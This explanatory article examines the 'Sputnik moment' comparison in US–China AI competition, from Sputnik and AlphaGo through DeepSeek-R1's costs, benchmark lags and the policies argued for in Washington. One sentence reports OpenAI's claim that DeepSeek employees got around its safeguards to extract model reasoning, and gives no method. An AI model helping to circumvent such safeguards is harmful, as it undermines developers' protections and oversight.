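# The "Sputnik moment" comparison in US–China AI rivalry

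## Sputnik in 1957, and China's response to AlphaGo and ChatGPT

A "Sputnik moment" occurs when people take a rival's technical success as a warning that their country is falling behind and must respond. The phrase goes back to 4 October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite, Sputnik 1. Since 2017 commentators, investors and politicians have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), first to China's reaction to Western programs and later to America's reaction to Chinese ones.

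Sputnik was a metal sphere weighing 184 pounds. The rocket that launched it worried Americans, because a country that could orbit a satellite could perhaps also drop a nuclear warhead on the United States. Lyndon Johnson, then Senate majority leader, told his party that the winner in space would have "total control over the earth". President Dwight Eisenhower was calmer, saying in *The President's News Conference* (1957) that the satellite raised his apprehensions "not one iota". He could not give some of his reasons in public. Secret U-2 spy plane photographs had shown him that Soviet missiles were still in early testing, according to the history *Eisenhower for Our Time* (2024). A NASA history adds that Sputnik crossed other countries' territory without protest, which set a useful precedent for the reconnaissance satellites he wanted.

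The first American attempt to launch a satellite failed on 6 December 1957, when a Vanguard rocket exploded on its launch pad in front of the press. An army team under Wernher von Braun then orbited Explorer 1 on 31 January 1958, according to NASA's *The Dawn of the Space Age*. DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise* dates the founding of the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the military research agency now called DARPA, to 7 February 1958. Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA on 29 July, and the agency opened on 1 October with 8,000 employees and an annual budget of $100 million, both taken over from an older aeronautics body. On 2 September he signed the National Defense Education Act, for which his administration had proposed $1.6 billion over four years. The defense budget rose by about $2 billion.

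People used the comparison well before they applied it to AI. President Barack Obama spoke of "our generation's Sputnik moment" in his January 2011 State of the Union address, where he called for more money for research and clean energy.

### The four claims

Someone who calls an event a Sputnik moment is claiming that it came as a surprise, that it showed the rival was ahead, that it caused the national response that followed, and that the response was needed. These claims are only partly true of Sputnik itself.

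The launch surprised the public more than the government. The United States and the Soviet Union had both promised satellites for the International Geophysical Year, a scientific program running from July 1957 to December 1958, and Eisenhower had heard for months that the Soviets were working on one. Historians disagree about how alarmed the public was. *Eisenhower for Our Time* describes a panic but also cites the historian Yanek Mieczkowski, who argues that politicians and journalists created the crisis and that most Americans stayed calm. A survey from the time supports his view. It found that 95 percent of Americans knew of Sputnik, but 40 percent had given it no serious thought, and four in five believed that their country was not behind the Soviets or would soon catch up.

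The Soviets were ahead in raw rocket power, partly because they needed it. Their engineers could not yet miniaturize instruments or make light alloys, and their missile guidance lagged behind America's. The deputy secretary of defense told Eisenhower that the army's Redstone rocket could have orbited a satellite a year or more earlier. The administration had chosen to keep its satellite program separate from its missile program, and it lost prestige as a result.

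ARPA and NASA clearly came out of the crisis. Sputnik also got the education act through Congress, but the idea for the act came earlier. Marion Folsom, the cabinet secretary responsible for education, recalled that he and Eisenhower had decided before the launch to push mathematics and science. In the Senate, the committee clerk Stewart E. McClure suggested that an education bill already under consideration would pass more easily if its sponsors presented it as a defense measure.

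The fourth claim is the hardest to settle. Eisenhower thought the extra defense money unnecessary, and historians have mostly endorsed his restraint, since the "missile gap" his critics warned of did not exist. But people who think the alarm was exaggerated can still be glad that NASA and the science teachers came out of it. People who like the comparison often mean that a fright, even a partly mistaken one, can get a country to do things it should have been doing anyway.

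When people apply the phrase to AI, they usually picture an AI race, in which the United States and China compete to be first to more capable AI and the winner gains a lasting advantage. This belief may lead to racing, which means developing AI faster, or with less care for safety, because a rival seems close or ahead. In many versions the finish line is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Observers follow the contest through frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Some of the strongest Chinese systems are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. US export controls, in force since October 2022 and revised since, limit sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making tools to China. The later term "DeepSeek moment" means a cheap and capable Chinese release that surprises the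 West. It is named after the company whose R1 model brought the Sputnik comparison to America in January 2025.

### AlphaGo and the plan of 2017

DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, built the program AlphaGo to play Go, the ancient Chinese board game. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol by four games to one, and in May 2017, at Wuzhen in China, it beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, in all three games. Two months later, the New York Times article *Beijing Wants A.I. to Be Made in China by 2030* (2017) referred to "a sort of Sputnik moment for China".

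The investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China, made the label famous. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), he writes that AlphaGo's victories were "both a challenge and an inspiration" to the Beijing technology district where he worked. He says more than 280 million people in China watched the 2016 games, which most Americans barely noticed. By his account, entrepreneurs, students and officials then all turned to AI at once, and the central government published a national AI plan less than two months after Ke Jie's last game against AlphaGo. Lee concedes that the excitement was somewhat less than America's in 1957.

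The State Council, China's cabinet, released that plan on 20 July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives its targets:

| Year | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep step with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion RMB | over 1 trillion RMB |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies world-leading | over 400 billion RMB | over 5 trillion RMB |
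| 2030 | World-leading overall; the world's primary AI innovation center | over 1 trillion RMB | over 10 trillion RMB |

The two-month interval is weaker evidence than it looks that the match caused the plan, though much of the popular case rests on it. The plan's text is dated as complete on 8 July, only six weeks after Ke's last game on 27 May. The Times had also reported in late May, in *Is China Outsmarting America in AI?* (2017), that the government was preparing a multibillion-dollar AI initiative and had already consulted professors about it, so Ke's defeat came too late to have started the work. Most people in China could not watch the match live either, because the authorities blocked the video coverage at the last minute. A Star Tribune review of Lee's book nonetheless dates the Sputnik moment to 27 May 2017. A Council on Foreign Relations article dates it to the Lee Sedol match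 of 2016, which was at least early enough to have influenced the plan.

Two professors who had advised the government on AI gave direct testimony for the earlier date, telling the Times that Lee Sedol's defeat had a profound impact on politicians in China. But the Times did not name them, and much of the later coverage relies on that one report. Quartz and The Verge, in *China and the US are battling to become the world's first AI superpower* (2017), retold the professors' account, and Axios, in *China declares AI war with U.S.* (2017), credited the Times for the label, so the four articles amount to roughly one piece of evidence. The security analyst Elsa Kania provides some independent support. Her *AlphaGo and Beyond* (2017), written six weeks before the plan appeared, connected AlphaGo's victories with the Chinese military's interest in "intelligentized" warfare.

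Planning already under way counts against the causal story. A brief from the Wilson Center (June 2017) lists two earlier central plans with a focus on AI. One was a five-year plan for the robotics industry, which three government bodies issued in April 2016. That was a month after the Lee Sedol match, and it is hard to believe they wrote the plan in that time. The other was a three-year AI program under the "Internet Plus" policy, which the State Council's own text cites as a foundation. Chinese researchers were not starting from nothing either. On 31 March 2016, about two weeks after AlphaGo's win, Fortune's *This Chinese AI Team Is Taking on Google's AlphaGo* (2016) reported that a team from China meant to challenge the program. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford researcher Jeffrey Ding lists it as a myth that the 2017 plan was the starting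 point of China's AI planning. He points out that local governments and companies had already been planning for AI, and that crucial parts of the national plan came from older science programs.

Ding also found a second trigger. In Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* (2019), he says that searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's main search engine, spiked after the Lee Sedol match, with a similar spike in late 2016, when the Obama White House published three reports on AI. Search counts measure public curiosity, so they cannot show what moved the State Council, but Ding adds that some Chinese policymakers took the reports as a sign that the United States was much further ahead in planning for AI. In the same article, Kania notes that the reports drew more attention in China than in the United States, and that Chinese readers expected a major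 American national strategy to follow, which as of 2019 had "not quite materialized".

The plan's text fits this explanation better than it fits the Go story. It opens by describing international competition, with the major developed countries issuing AI strategies and trying to seize the initiative. It then describes China's slowing economy and aging population, and acknowledges that the country lags developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. The opening does not mention Go. Most likely, the 2016 match made AI vivid to politicians and the public, and so helped turn scattered programs into a national priority, while the White House reports provided something closer to a model.

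AlphaGo also fits the Sputnik comparison poorly because no government built it. The Soviet Union was a hostile state with nuclear weapons, and it launched Sputnik on a military rocket in 1957. AlphaGo was a board-game program that a company's London laboratory demonstrated in 2016. To read the result as an American lead over China, people in Beijing had to treat Google, its British subsidiary and the US government as one competitor. Lee's version of the comparison is looser and easier to defend because he writes of Western technology companies that seemed poised to extend their dominance into a new field.

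Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity investment in AI rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), by Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The firm ABI Research counted only 19 Chinese deals in 2017, compared with 155 American ones, so a few very large investments could account for much of the increase.

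Bingchun Meng, a media scholar at the London School of Economics, argues in *This is China's Sputnik moment* (2023) that the logic of international capital and the logic of a state bent on development converge in how people in China talk about AI. Her study draws on policy documents, news reports and fieldwork in the cities of Shenzhen and Guiyang. In practice, the politics is much less uniform and depends on how state policy, the digital economy and the people with a stake in it interact in a given place. Lee's own position illustrates the convergence. He raises money for Chinese AI start-ups, and many of the investors in his fund are Chinese government entities, according to The Wire China. He therefore had something to gain from a national mobilization, though this doesn't make his argument wrong.

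### ChatGPT

By the early 2020s many in the Communist Party believed that China had largely caught up. Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and the country published more AI research than any other. Lee had written that data was the new oil and China the new Saudi Arabia. Then in November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could write fluently on almost any subject, including in Chinese.

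On the first two claims, ChatGPT fits the comparison better than AlphaGo. *ChatGPT's rise has China scrambling to catch up* (Gordon, 2023) reports that ChatGPT appears to have surprised the Chinese technology giants despite a decade of heavy investment. It also showed an American lead in a product that those companies wanted to sell. When Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, users posted side-by-side answers that embarrassed the company.

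The companies responded within weeks. *China's ChatGPT Fever* (Zhang, 2023) reported that every major technology company in China was working on a chatbot by 21 February 2023. By then, a co-founder of the food-delivery company Meituan had also come out of retirement, promising to build a Chinese OpenAI. Lee founded his own start-up, 01.AI, in March. In a white paper released on 13 February, Beijing's city government named ChatGPT and promised to support leading companies building comparable models. The city also opened 15,880 public-sector datasets for training. In March, delegates to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, discussed how to support domestic language models, according to *The ChatGPT Rush Hastens China's Race in Artificial Intelligence* (Shan and Chua, 2023).

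Some Chinese commentators doubted that the country's problem was a lack of effort. Xiao Fang, a business reporter whose article Zhang translated, blamed the poor quality of Chinese text online and an internet industry that chased quick profits. Xiao Fang quoted figures that put English at 60.4 percent of the content on the world's ten million top-ranked websites and Chinese at 1.4 percent, although the two languages had similar numbers of users. This is hard to reconcile with Lee's description of China as the Saudi Arabia of data. If Xiao Fang was right, rushing to copy ChatGPT would not have solved the underlying problems.

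Chinese experts compared ChatGPT to the moon landing instead. Jiang reports in *ChatGPT is a 'moon landing' moment for AI, Chinese experts say* that the computer scientist Yuan Jinghui, speaking in a panel discussion that the web portal Sina streamed live, judged the leap in language ability to be as important as the 1969 landing. The choice matters a little because calling ChatGPT a Sputnik moment adds a warning. People admire the moon landing whoever gets there, and comparing ChatGPT to it does not by itself call for a national response.

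The central government's first formal move on chatbots was restrictive. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images). Developers would have had to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and outputs, a standard that Singer and Sheehan call effectively impossible. Scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version, released in July, adopted many of the suggestions. The state's economic planning commission signed it directly after the regulator, a sign in the Chinese system that growth now counted for more. The rules still required chatbots to uphold "core socialist values".

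Singer and Sheehan see a cycle in which China's leaders loosen control and use technology for growth when they feel technologically weak, then reassert control when they feel strong. The years from 2017 to early 2020 were permissive, with heavy investment and little regulation. As confidence grew, officials cracked down. They halted the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant Group, fined the e-commerce company Alibaba $2.8 billion and wrote strict rules for recommendation algorithms. ChatGPT then set off a period of catching up that lasted until early 2025.

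If Singer and Sheehan are right, a foreign breakthrough affects Chinese policy by changing how the leadership sees its own position. But China had many other problems around the same time. Growth fell to 3.1 percent in 2022, protests broke out against the pandemic lockdowns, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent by June 2023. The American export controls of October 2022, announced less than two months before ChatGPT came out, looked at the time like a possibly fatal threat to Chinese AI. Any of these could have persuaded Beijing to go easier on its technology companies. Singer and Sheehan note that technological confidence and economic growth had moved together since 2017, which makes it very hard to say how much of the loosening was due to ChatGPT. The two first diverged in early 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 restored the leadership's confidence while the economy stayed weak.

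## DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025: was the comparison accurate?

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company financed by a hedge fund, released a language model called V3 in late December 2024, but few people outside the field noticed. It released R1 on 20 January 2025, and its free chatbot app soon reached the top of the App Store chart. On Sunday 26 January the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment", as Hetzner reported in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’* (2025). The next day shares in Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, fell by about 17 percent, and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

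R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek started from V3, which had learned mainly by predicting text, and trained it further by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning of this kind, the model attempts many mathematics, programming and other problems with checkable answers, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI had introduced reasoning models in September 2024 with an early version of o1.

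Within days of the market fall, Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, judged in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that R1 essentially replicated OpenAI's o1, with similar results. R1 scores 139.3 on the capability index of the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A later edition of the index gives o1 142.7, so o1 was probably a little better. But unlike o1, R1 was open-weight and showed users its chain of reasoning. Amodei suspects that showing the reasoning was one of the main reasons R1 attracted so much attention.

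### What the models cost

Much of the alarm came from the $5.6 million training cost in DeepSeek's paper on V3, published when people believed that American companies were spending billions. DeepSeek got this figure by multiplying the roughly 2.8 million chip hours in its final training run by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It leaves out salaries, data, earlier research and failed experiments. Bank of America called it "misleading" for this reason, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2025), although DeepSeek's paper had said that the figure excluded earlier research. Amodei cites reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek owned 50,000 Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion.

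The $5.6 million also excludes the extra training that turned V3 into R1. In September 2025 DeepSeek put the cost of that training at $294,000. This figure again covers only chip time, but it is consistent with Amodei's guess that the step was "probably very cheap".

American models had not cost billions to train. Amodei says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Anthropic model closest to V3, cost "a few $10M's". If that means $30 million to $50 million, V3 was five to nine times cheaper, which is impressive but far less than several hundred times cheaper.

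The cost of reaching a given level of performance also falls every year, so a later model ought to be cheaper. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, compared V3 with this trend in testimony to a House subcommittee on 8 April 2025 (*Written Testimony of Tim Fist*). He treats V3 as roughly equal to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had reportedly finished training about eight months earlier. He estimates that, on the type of chip DeepSeek used, three months of training would have required about 20,000 chips for Sonnet and about 2,000 for V3, a tenth of the computing. Fist puts the industry's usual fall in cost at about fourfold a year, which predicts a fall of about 2.5-fold over eight months (4^(8/12)).

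Fist concludes that V3 "wasn't too far off" the trend, but his own figures support this only loosely. If costs fall fourfold each year, a tenfold reduction should take about 20 months. DeepSeek achieved it in eight, so by these figures V3 was about a year ahead of the trend.

Amodei reconciles V3 with the trend by arguing that it was the weaker model and that the difference in quality was worth a factor of two in training cost, an estimate he calls generous to DeepSeek. With that discount included, the trend over Fist's eight months predicts a fivefold reduction in cost, and V3 beats that by only a factor of two. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, on yaroslavvb's personal web page, gives the discount some outside support by matching V3 with Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model released 9.8 months earlier. But Amodei was judging a competitor, and he did not publish the exact cost of his own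 model.

The estimates are uncertain in other ways. Epoch AI is confident of its computing estimate for V3 but labels the one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet "speculative", and its figures give a ratio of eight rather than ten. The fourfold yearly fall combines better algorithms with cheaper hardware, whereas Fist's calculation assumes the same chips for both models. A fair trend for computing alone would be slower, which would make V3 look more unusual. These estimates put V3 somewhere between on trend and about a year ahead of it. DeepSeek's engineers had done good work, but Amodei was probably right that they had not changed the economics of the field.

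### Was it a surprise?

The release surprised investors and politicians. In *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* (2025), written for the British defense think tank RUSI, researcher Huw Roberts says the panic arose because competitive models seemed to need less computing than the market had assumed and American companies seemed to face stronger Chinese competition. He puts the one-day loss for US technology stocks at $1 trillion.

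Specialists had less reason to be surprised. Amodei calls V3 the real innovation and says people should have noticed it a month earlier, as Anthropic "certainly did". Fist told the subcommittee that DeepSeek's impact caught Washington off guard even though its research was public and its use of American chips was well known. In 1957 the government had been less surprised than the public, but in 2025 it was surprised along with everyone else, and the people who knew most worked for AI companies.

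Amodei found the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling". He thinks that when training gets cheaper, companies spend the savings on training better models rather than buying fewer chips. The news surprised investors, but if he is right, they drew the wrong conclusion from it.

### Was China ahead?

Fist calls the analogy "rhetorically powerful, but technically misleading" and names three differences from Sputnik. Sputnik was a dramatic leap in capability, while DeepSeek's best advances were comparable to American models from mid-2024. The Soviet technology was closed, but DeepSeek gave its models away. The Soviets built Sputnik with their own technology, whereas DeepSeek relied on Nvidia's chips and on the Transformer, a model design that Google researchers published in 2017.

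The lack of a leap is the most important of these differences, and the evidence for it is good. Fist estimated that V3 was eight months behind, and R1 was closer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1 130 days behind the first proprietary model with the same score. Counting back from 20 January gives 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released its first reasoning models, so DeepSeek took about four months to match them.

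R1 also came at an unusually favorable time. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around R1's release. Amodei's explanation is that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending a small amount still produced large gains. Several companies could therefore produce good reasoning models, but he expected this to end once they all spent more.

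R1's openness makes it less like Sputnik, but no less important. Anyone could download R1 and test it, whereas outsiders had to guess how good Soviet rockets were. Roberts adds that Western companies could adopt DeepSeek's methods and apply them with more computing power. But giving the model away also helped DeepSeek spread, and DeepSeek competes with American companies for customers, which Sputnik never did. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for testing AI models, reported in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) that downloads of DeepSeek models had grown by nearly 1,000 percent since January.

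DeepSeek depended on American technology in January 2025. It trained its models on Nvidia's H800, a chip that the first export controls allowed Nvidia to sell to China. Washington banned such sales in October 2023, but according to Roberts, DeepSeek had obtained its chips before then. DeepSeek's founder said that the company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money.

Roberts argues that a genuine Sputnik moment would require China to surpass American capabilities, which he says could happen in two ways. Chinese companies might use cheap models across the economy so much more effectively than American companies that a productivity gap opens up. Or Chinese researchers might succeed with a different approach, such as brain-inspired AI, while American companies put all their money into making models larger. Only the second would be a sudden shock. In the first case,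 Americans would realize gradually that they had chosen the wrong path, so people probably wouldn't call it a "moment".

### The case for the comparison

The journalist Fareed Zakaria, in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, calls the episode "in some ways a much bigger deal than Sputnik". Few people in 1957 thought the Soviet economy as a whole was more technologically advanced than America's. DeepSeek, a private company, had succeeded at low cost in what he considers the most important technology for the future, despite years of American efforts to keep advanced chips out of China.

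Zakaria assumes that R1 performed as well as the best American models and sometimes better, but the measurements do not quite support this. He also admits that the true cost was unclear, as was how much DeepSeek had used American models for training. But his argument does not depend on full parity, because Americans had expected their money and chips to keep them well ahead, and a Chinese company was only a few months behind. Amodei disliked the alarm but accepts part of this argument. He writes that a Chinese company was, for the first time, the one to demonstrate the expected fall in costs, and he calls this "geopolitically significant".

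People can also defend the phrase without claiming that China was ahead, because a rival that is only catching up can still serve as a warning. The original Sputnik did not put the Soviet Union ahead in most things either. On this reading, Andreessen was right, because R1 did shock Americans into paying attention.

This defense works, but it means the phrase mainly describes the audience. Readers are also likely to take it as a claim about which country is ahead. Andreessen's one-sentence post made no such claim, but Hetzner's report on it suggested that China had caught up with the United States and might be about to overtake it.

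The British writer Kenan Malik (2025) argues in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment* that the analogy reveals less about DeepSeek than about "American neuroses". If researchers at an American university had built R1, he writes, people would most likely have celebrated it without the global tumult. He thinks R1's real effect was on the economics of AI, because DeepSeek had matched leading models at a fraction of the cost and so damaged the mystique that helps Silicon Valley raise money.

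Malik is probably right about the politicians. He is less convincing about the stock market, since investors who thought AI would need fewer chips had a reason to sell Nvidia regardless of who had built R1. He also concedes more to DeepSeek than Fist or Amodei do, calling its chatbot as capable as other leading models. If that were true, the alarm would be easier to justify.

### The gap since R1

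Several groups have since measured how far behind Chinese models are. They usually take a model's score, find the first American or closed model that reached it, and count the time between the two. Epoch AI does this by country with its own index. CAISI tested DeepSeek's next major model on nine benchmarks, some private, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the newsletter writer scaling01 examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete, and Raschka uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

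| Date | Source | Models behind | Models ahead | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese, since 2023 | American | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| May 2026 | NIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro | American | about 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight, since January 2026 | Closed | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 | American | 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's index; 1.2 to 1.6 on Artificial Analysis's |
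| September 2026 | Mozilla | Open-weight | Closed | about 4.4 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Closed | 93 days |

The comparisons between open-weight and closed models are also rough comparisons between China and the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as good as American models two months older. On benchmarks CAISI had committed to in advance, it performed like OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. V4 scored 90 percent on a public set of science questions, and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a private programming test, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. *How far behind are open models?* also shows a larger gap on private benchmarks, with open models 8 to 10 months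 behind, compared with 4 to 6 on public ones. Companies can tune a model for tests they can see, so the private results are probably the better guide to general ability.

The gap also depends on the skill tested. In cyberattack tests by British and American government institutes in July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

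CAISI is part of the US government, which wants America to win the AI race. When CAISI published its 2025 evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". The evaluation compared R1 with GPT-5, which came out more than six months after R1, so it does not show how R1 performed against its rivals when it was new. But CAISI's results have not all favored American companies. In 2025 it found that an American model cost 35 percent less to use than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance, but in 2026 it found that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

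News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 percent in October. A gap of a few percent can still mean several months of work. In early 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about 5 percent of the leading scores, which corresponds to the four-month lag in the table.

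Raschka's figures are the most useful for following the gap over time because he puts all the models on one scale. R1 was 130 days behind American models when its weights came out, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. China has narrowed the gap since January 2025 but has not taken the lead. The true gap may be larger, since Raschka counts only public models and American laboratories may have reached those scores earlier in private.

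China leads in open-weight models. Raschka puts the best American one, Amazon Ergo, 177 days behind the best closed models, about three months further behind than the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The slower kind of Sputnik moment that Roberts describes is also hard to rule out, because none of these benchmarks measures how well factories and offices use AI.

Fist's point about American technology has weakened somewhat, because DeepSeek moved to chips from the Chinese company Huawei with V4. Amodei had written in January 2025 that China's own chips would not be able to compete with American ones "any time soon". But running a finished model on new hardware is easier than training one there, since training ties thousands of chips together for weeks. DeepSeek would have to train on Huawei chips as well to escape the dependence that Fist described. V4 also runs on American hardware, and CAISI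 used Nvidia chips to test it. Chinese companies may depend on American models too, and Huawei's chips would not change that. According to scaling01, Anthropic has repeatedly accused Chinese laboratories of using its models' answers to train their own.

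## What policies were argued for in its name

People in Washington cited DeepSeek's R1 model in support of contradictory policies. On 8 April 2025, a House science subcommittee held a hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". Adam Thierer, one of the four witnesses, accepted the Sputnik comparison and wanted lighter regulation. Another witness, Tim Fist, called the comparison misleading but wanted the government to do more.

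Thierer (2025), a fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, told a committee that his "worst fears" had come true and China had caught up. Ten months earlier, he had told another committee that America was lucky China had not yet surprised it with a powerful AI system. The most far-reaching of his eight requests was for a national framework that would override or suspend almost 1,000 pending state and local AI proposals. He also wanted federal agencies to look for existing policies that hold AI back, and he asked for competitive energy markets, more foreign engineers and support for open-source AI. He did not expect export controls to "bottle up" Chinese progress, and he was also skeptical of industrial policy.

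Thierer invoked Sputnik as a warning but argued for regulating AI lightly, as a Republican Congress and the Clinton administration had done with the internet in the 1990s. The US response to the 1957 launch relied on new federal agencies and public money. Fist called for something similar, despite rejecting the comparison.

Fist wanted Washington to keep its export controls, which he called the main and perhaps only obstacle to Chinese parity with the United States. He also asked for federal prizes for American open-source models and for a research program, as ambitious as the Human Genome Project, on how AI models work inside. To avoid another surprise, he proposed a team of experts, perhaps at the standards institute NIST, to predict what unreleased foreign models could do and advise on where to set export limits. The team would need people who had worked on frontier models. Fist noted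 that many of them were in their 20s and almost none worked for the government, where the median scientist or engineer was over 45.

The two witnesses disagreed mainly about whether withholding chips from China works. DeepSeek's R1 is poor evidence that it fails, because the first export controls had allowed the sale of the chips DeepSeek used. But after more than two years of controls, a Chinese company was still only months behind its American rivals. The witnesses agreed more on other matters than their views of Sputnik suggest, since both asked for help with open-source AI, energy and talent.

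Others at the hearing had other priorities. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, asked for public funding of basic AI research, datasets and computing, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research body. Zoe Lofgren, the science committee's senior Democrat, criticized the Trump administration's cuts to federal science agencies, TechTarget reported. Haley Stevens (2025), the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, mentioned the "sputnik moment" label but said R1 did not show that China had overtaken the United States, at least not yet.

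### Politicians and investors

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, used the phrase on 27 January, the day Nvidia's shares fell. In *Artificial Intelligence*, his remarks in the Congressional Record, he said the news was "precisely why" he had made AI a priority in the previous Congress. In a longer speech, *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, he called R1 jarring but "nothing compared to" what would happen if China reached AGI first. He asked for legislation and investment but did not name a bill or a sum.

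David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said R1 strengthened the case for President Donald Trump's repeal of Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Biden had signed the order in October 2023, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Among other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. In the statement, which Thierer quotes, Sacks argued that the order had "hamstrung" American companies without considering whether China would accept similar limits. But DeepSeek built R1 under China's 2023 chatbot regulations, so its success does not show what companies can do without regulation.

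Alex Rampell (2025), in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, wrote that the Sputnik analogy "probably understates" the event, since AI could change almost every kind of work. Rampell works at Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm whose co-founder had posted the phrase five days earlier. He argued that Biden's attempts to contain China and discourage open-source AI had only limited America's own lead, and he called for open innovation and light regulation. He also wrote that overregulation and a restrictive business climate had cut the number of new start-ups in China from 51,302 in 2018 to about 260 by 2024. If so, DeepSeek caught up despite much heavier regulation than America's, which makes it hard to blame American regulation for the narrowing gap.

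In mid-April, the House Select Committee on China published a report treating DeepSeek as a security threat that had exploited American technology. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning. The committee recommended wider export controls and a ban on federal purchases of Chinese AI models, according to Claims Journal (2025). Trump, by contrast, had called DeepSeek's progress "good".

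| Speaker | Reading of the event | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Schumer | A Sputnik moment; China is catching up | Legislation and investment |
| Sacks | Evidence that the race is close | Support for the repeal of Biden's order |
| Rampell | Bigger than Sputnik | Open-source AI and light regulation |
| House Select Committee | A security threat that exploits American technology | Wider export controls; no federal purchases of Chinese models |
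| Thierer | A Sputnik moment; China has caught up | Lighter regulation, a block on state laws, no reliance on export controls |
| Fist | A misleading comparison; China is about eight months behind | Export controls, federal research, a team to watch foreign models |

Whether someone accepted the comparison was a poor guide to the policies they wanted. Calling something a Sputnik moment means claiming that the country must respond, without specifying how. Even doubters wanted a response. Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) reported that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether DeepSeek was as powerful as it claimed but still wanted to keep America's best models out of Chinese hands.

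### Did the shock change policy?

The dates are evidence against the claim that the shock over R1 caused the national response. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the day R1 came out. At the White House on 21 January, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centers. Trump signed his own AI order on 23 January, four days before the panic.

That order told officials to write an AI action plan within 180 days, so the July 2025 plan also originated before the panic. It calls for fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction of data centers, more government purchases of AI and pressure against state AI laws, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026). R1 may have influenced the details, most plausibly the plan's support for open-weight models, but Trump had already chosen the direction.

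Members of Congress agreed that DeepSeek was a threat, but NOTUS's *China's DeepSeek AI Is Freaking Out Lawmakers* found that they all had different ideas about what to do. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, going against what Thierer had asked for. In April 2025, the administration began requiring licenses to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but in July it agreed to grant them.

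DeepSeek did prompt some smaller measures. Within weeks, federal agencies and congressional offices barred their staff from using its products. In June 2025 members of Congress introduced a bill to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies, much as the Select Committee had recommended. Newsday reported that the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, opened a hearing on the subject by declaring "a new Cold War".

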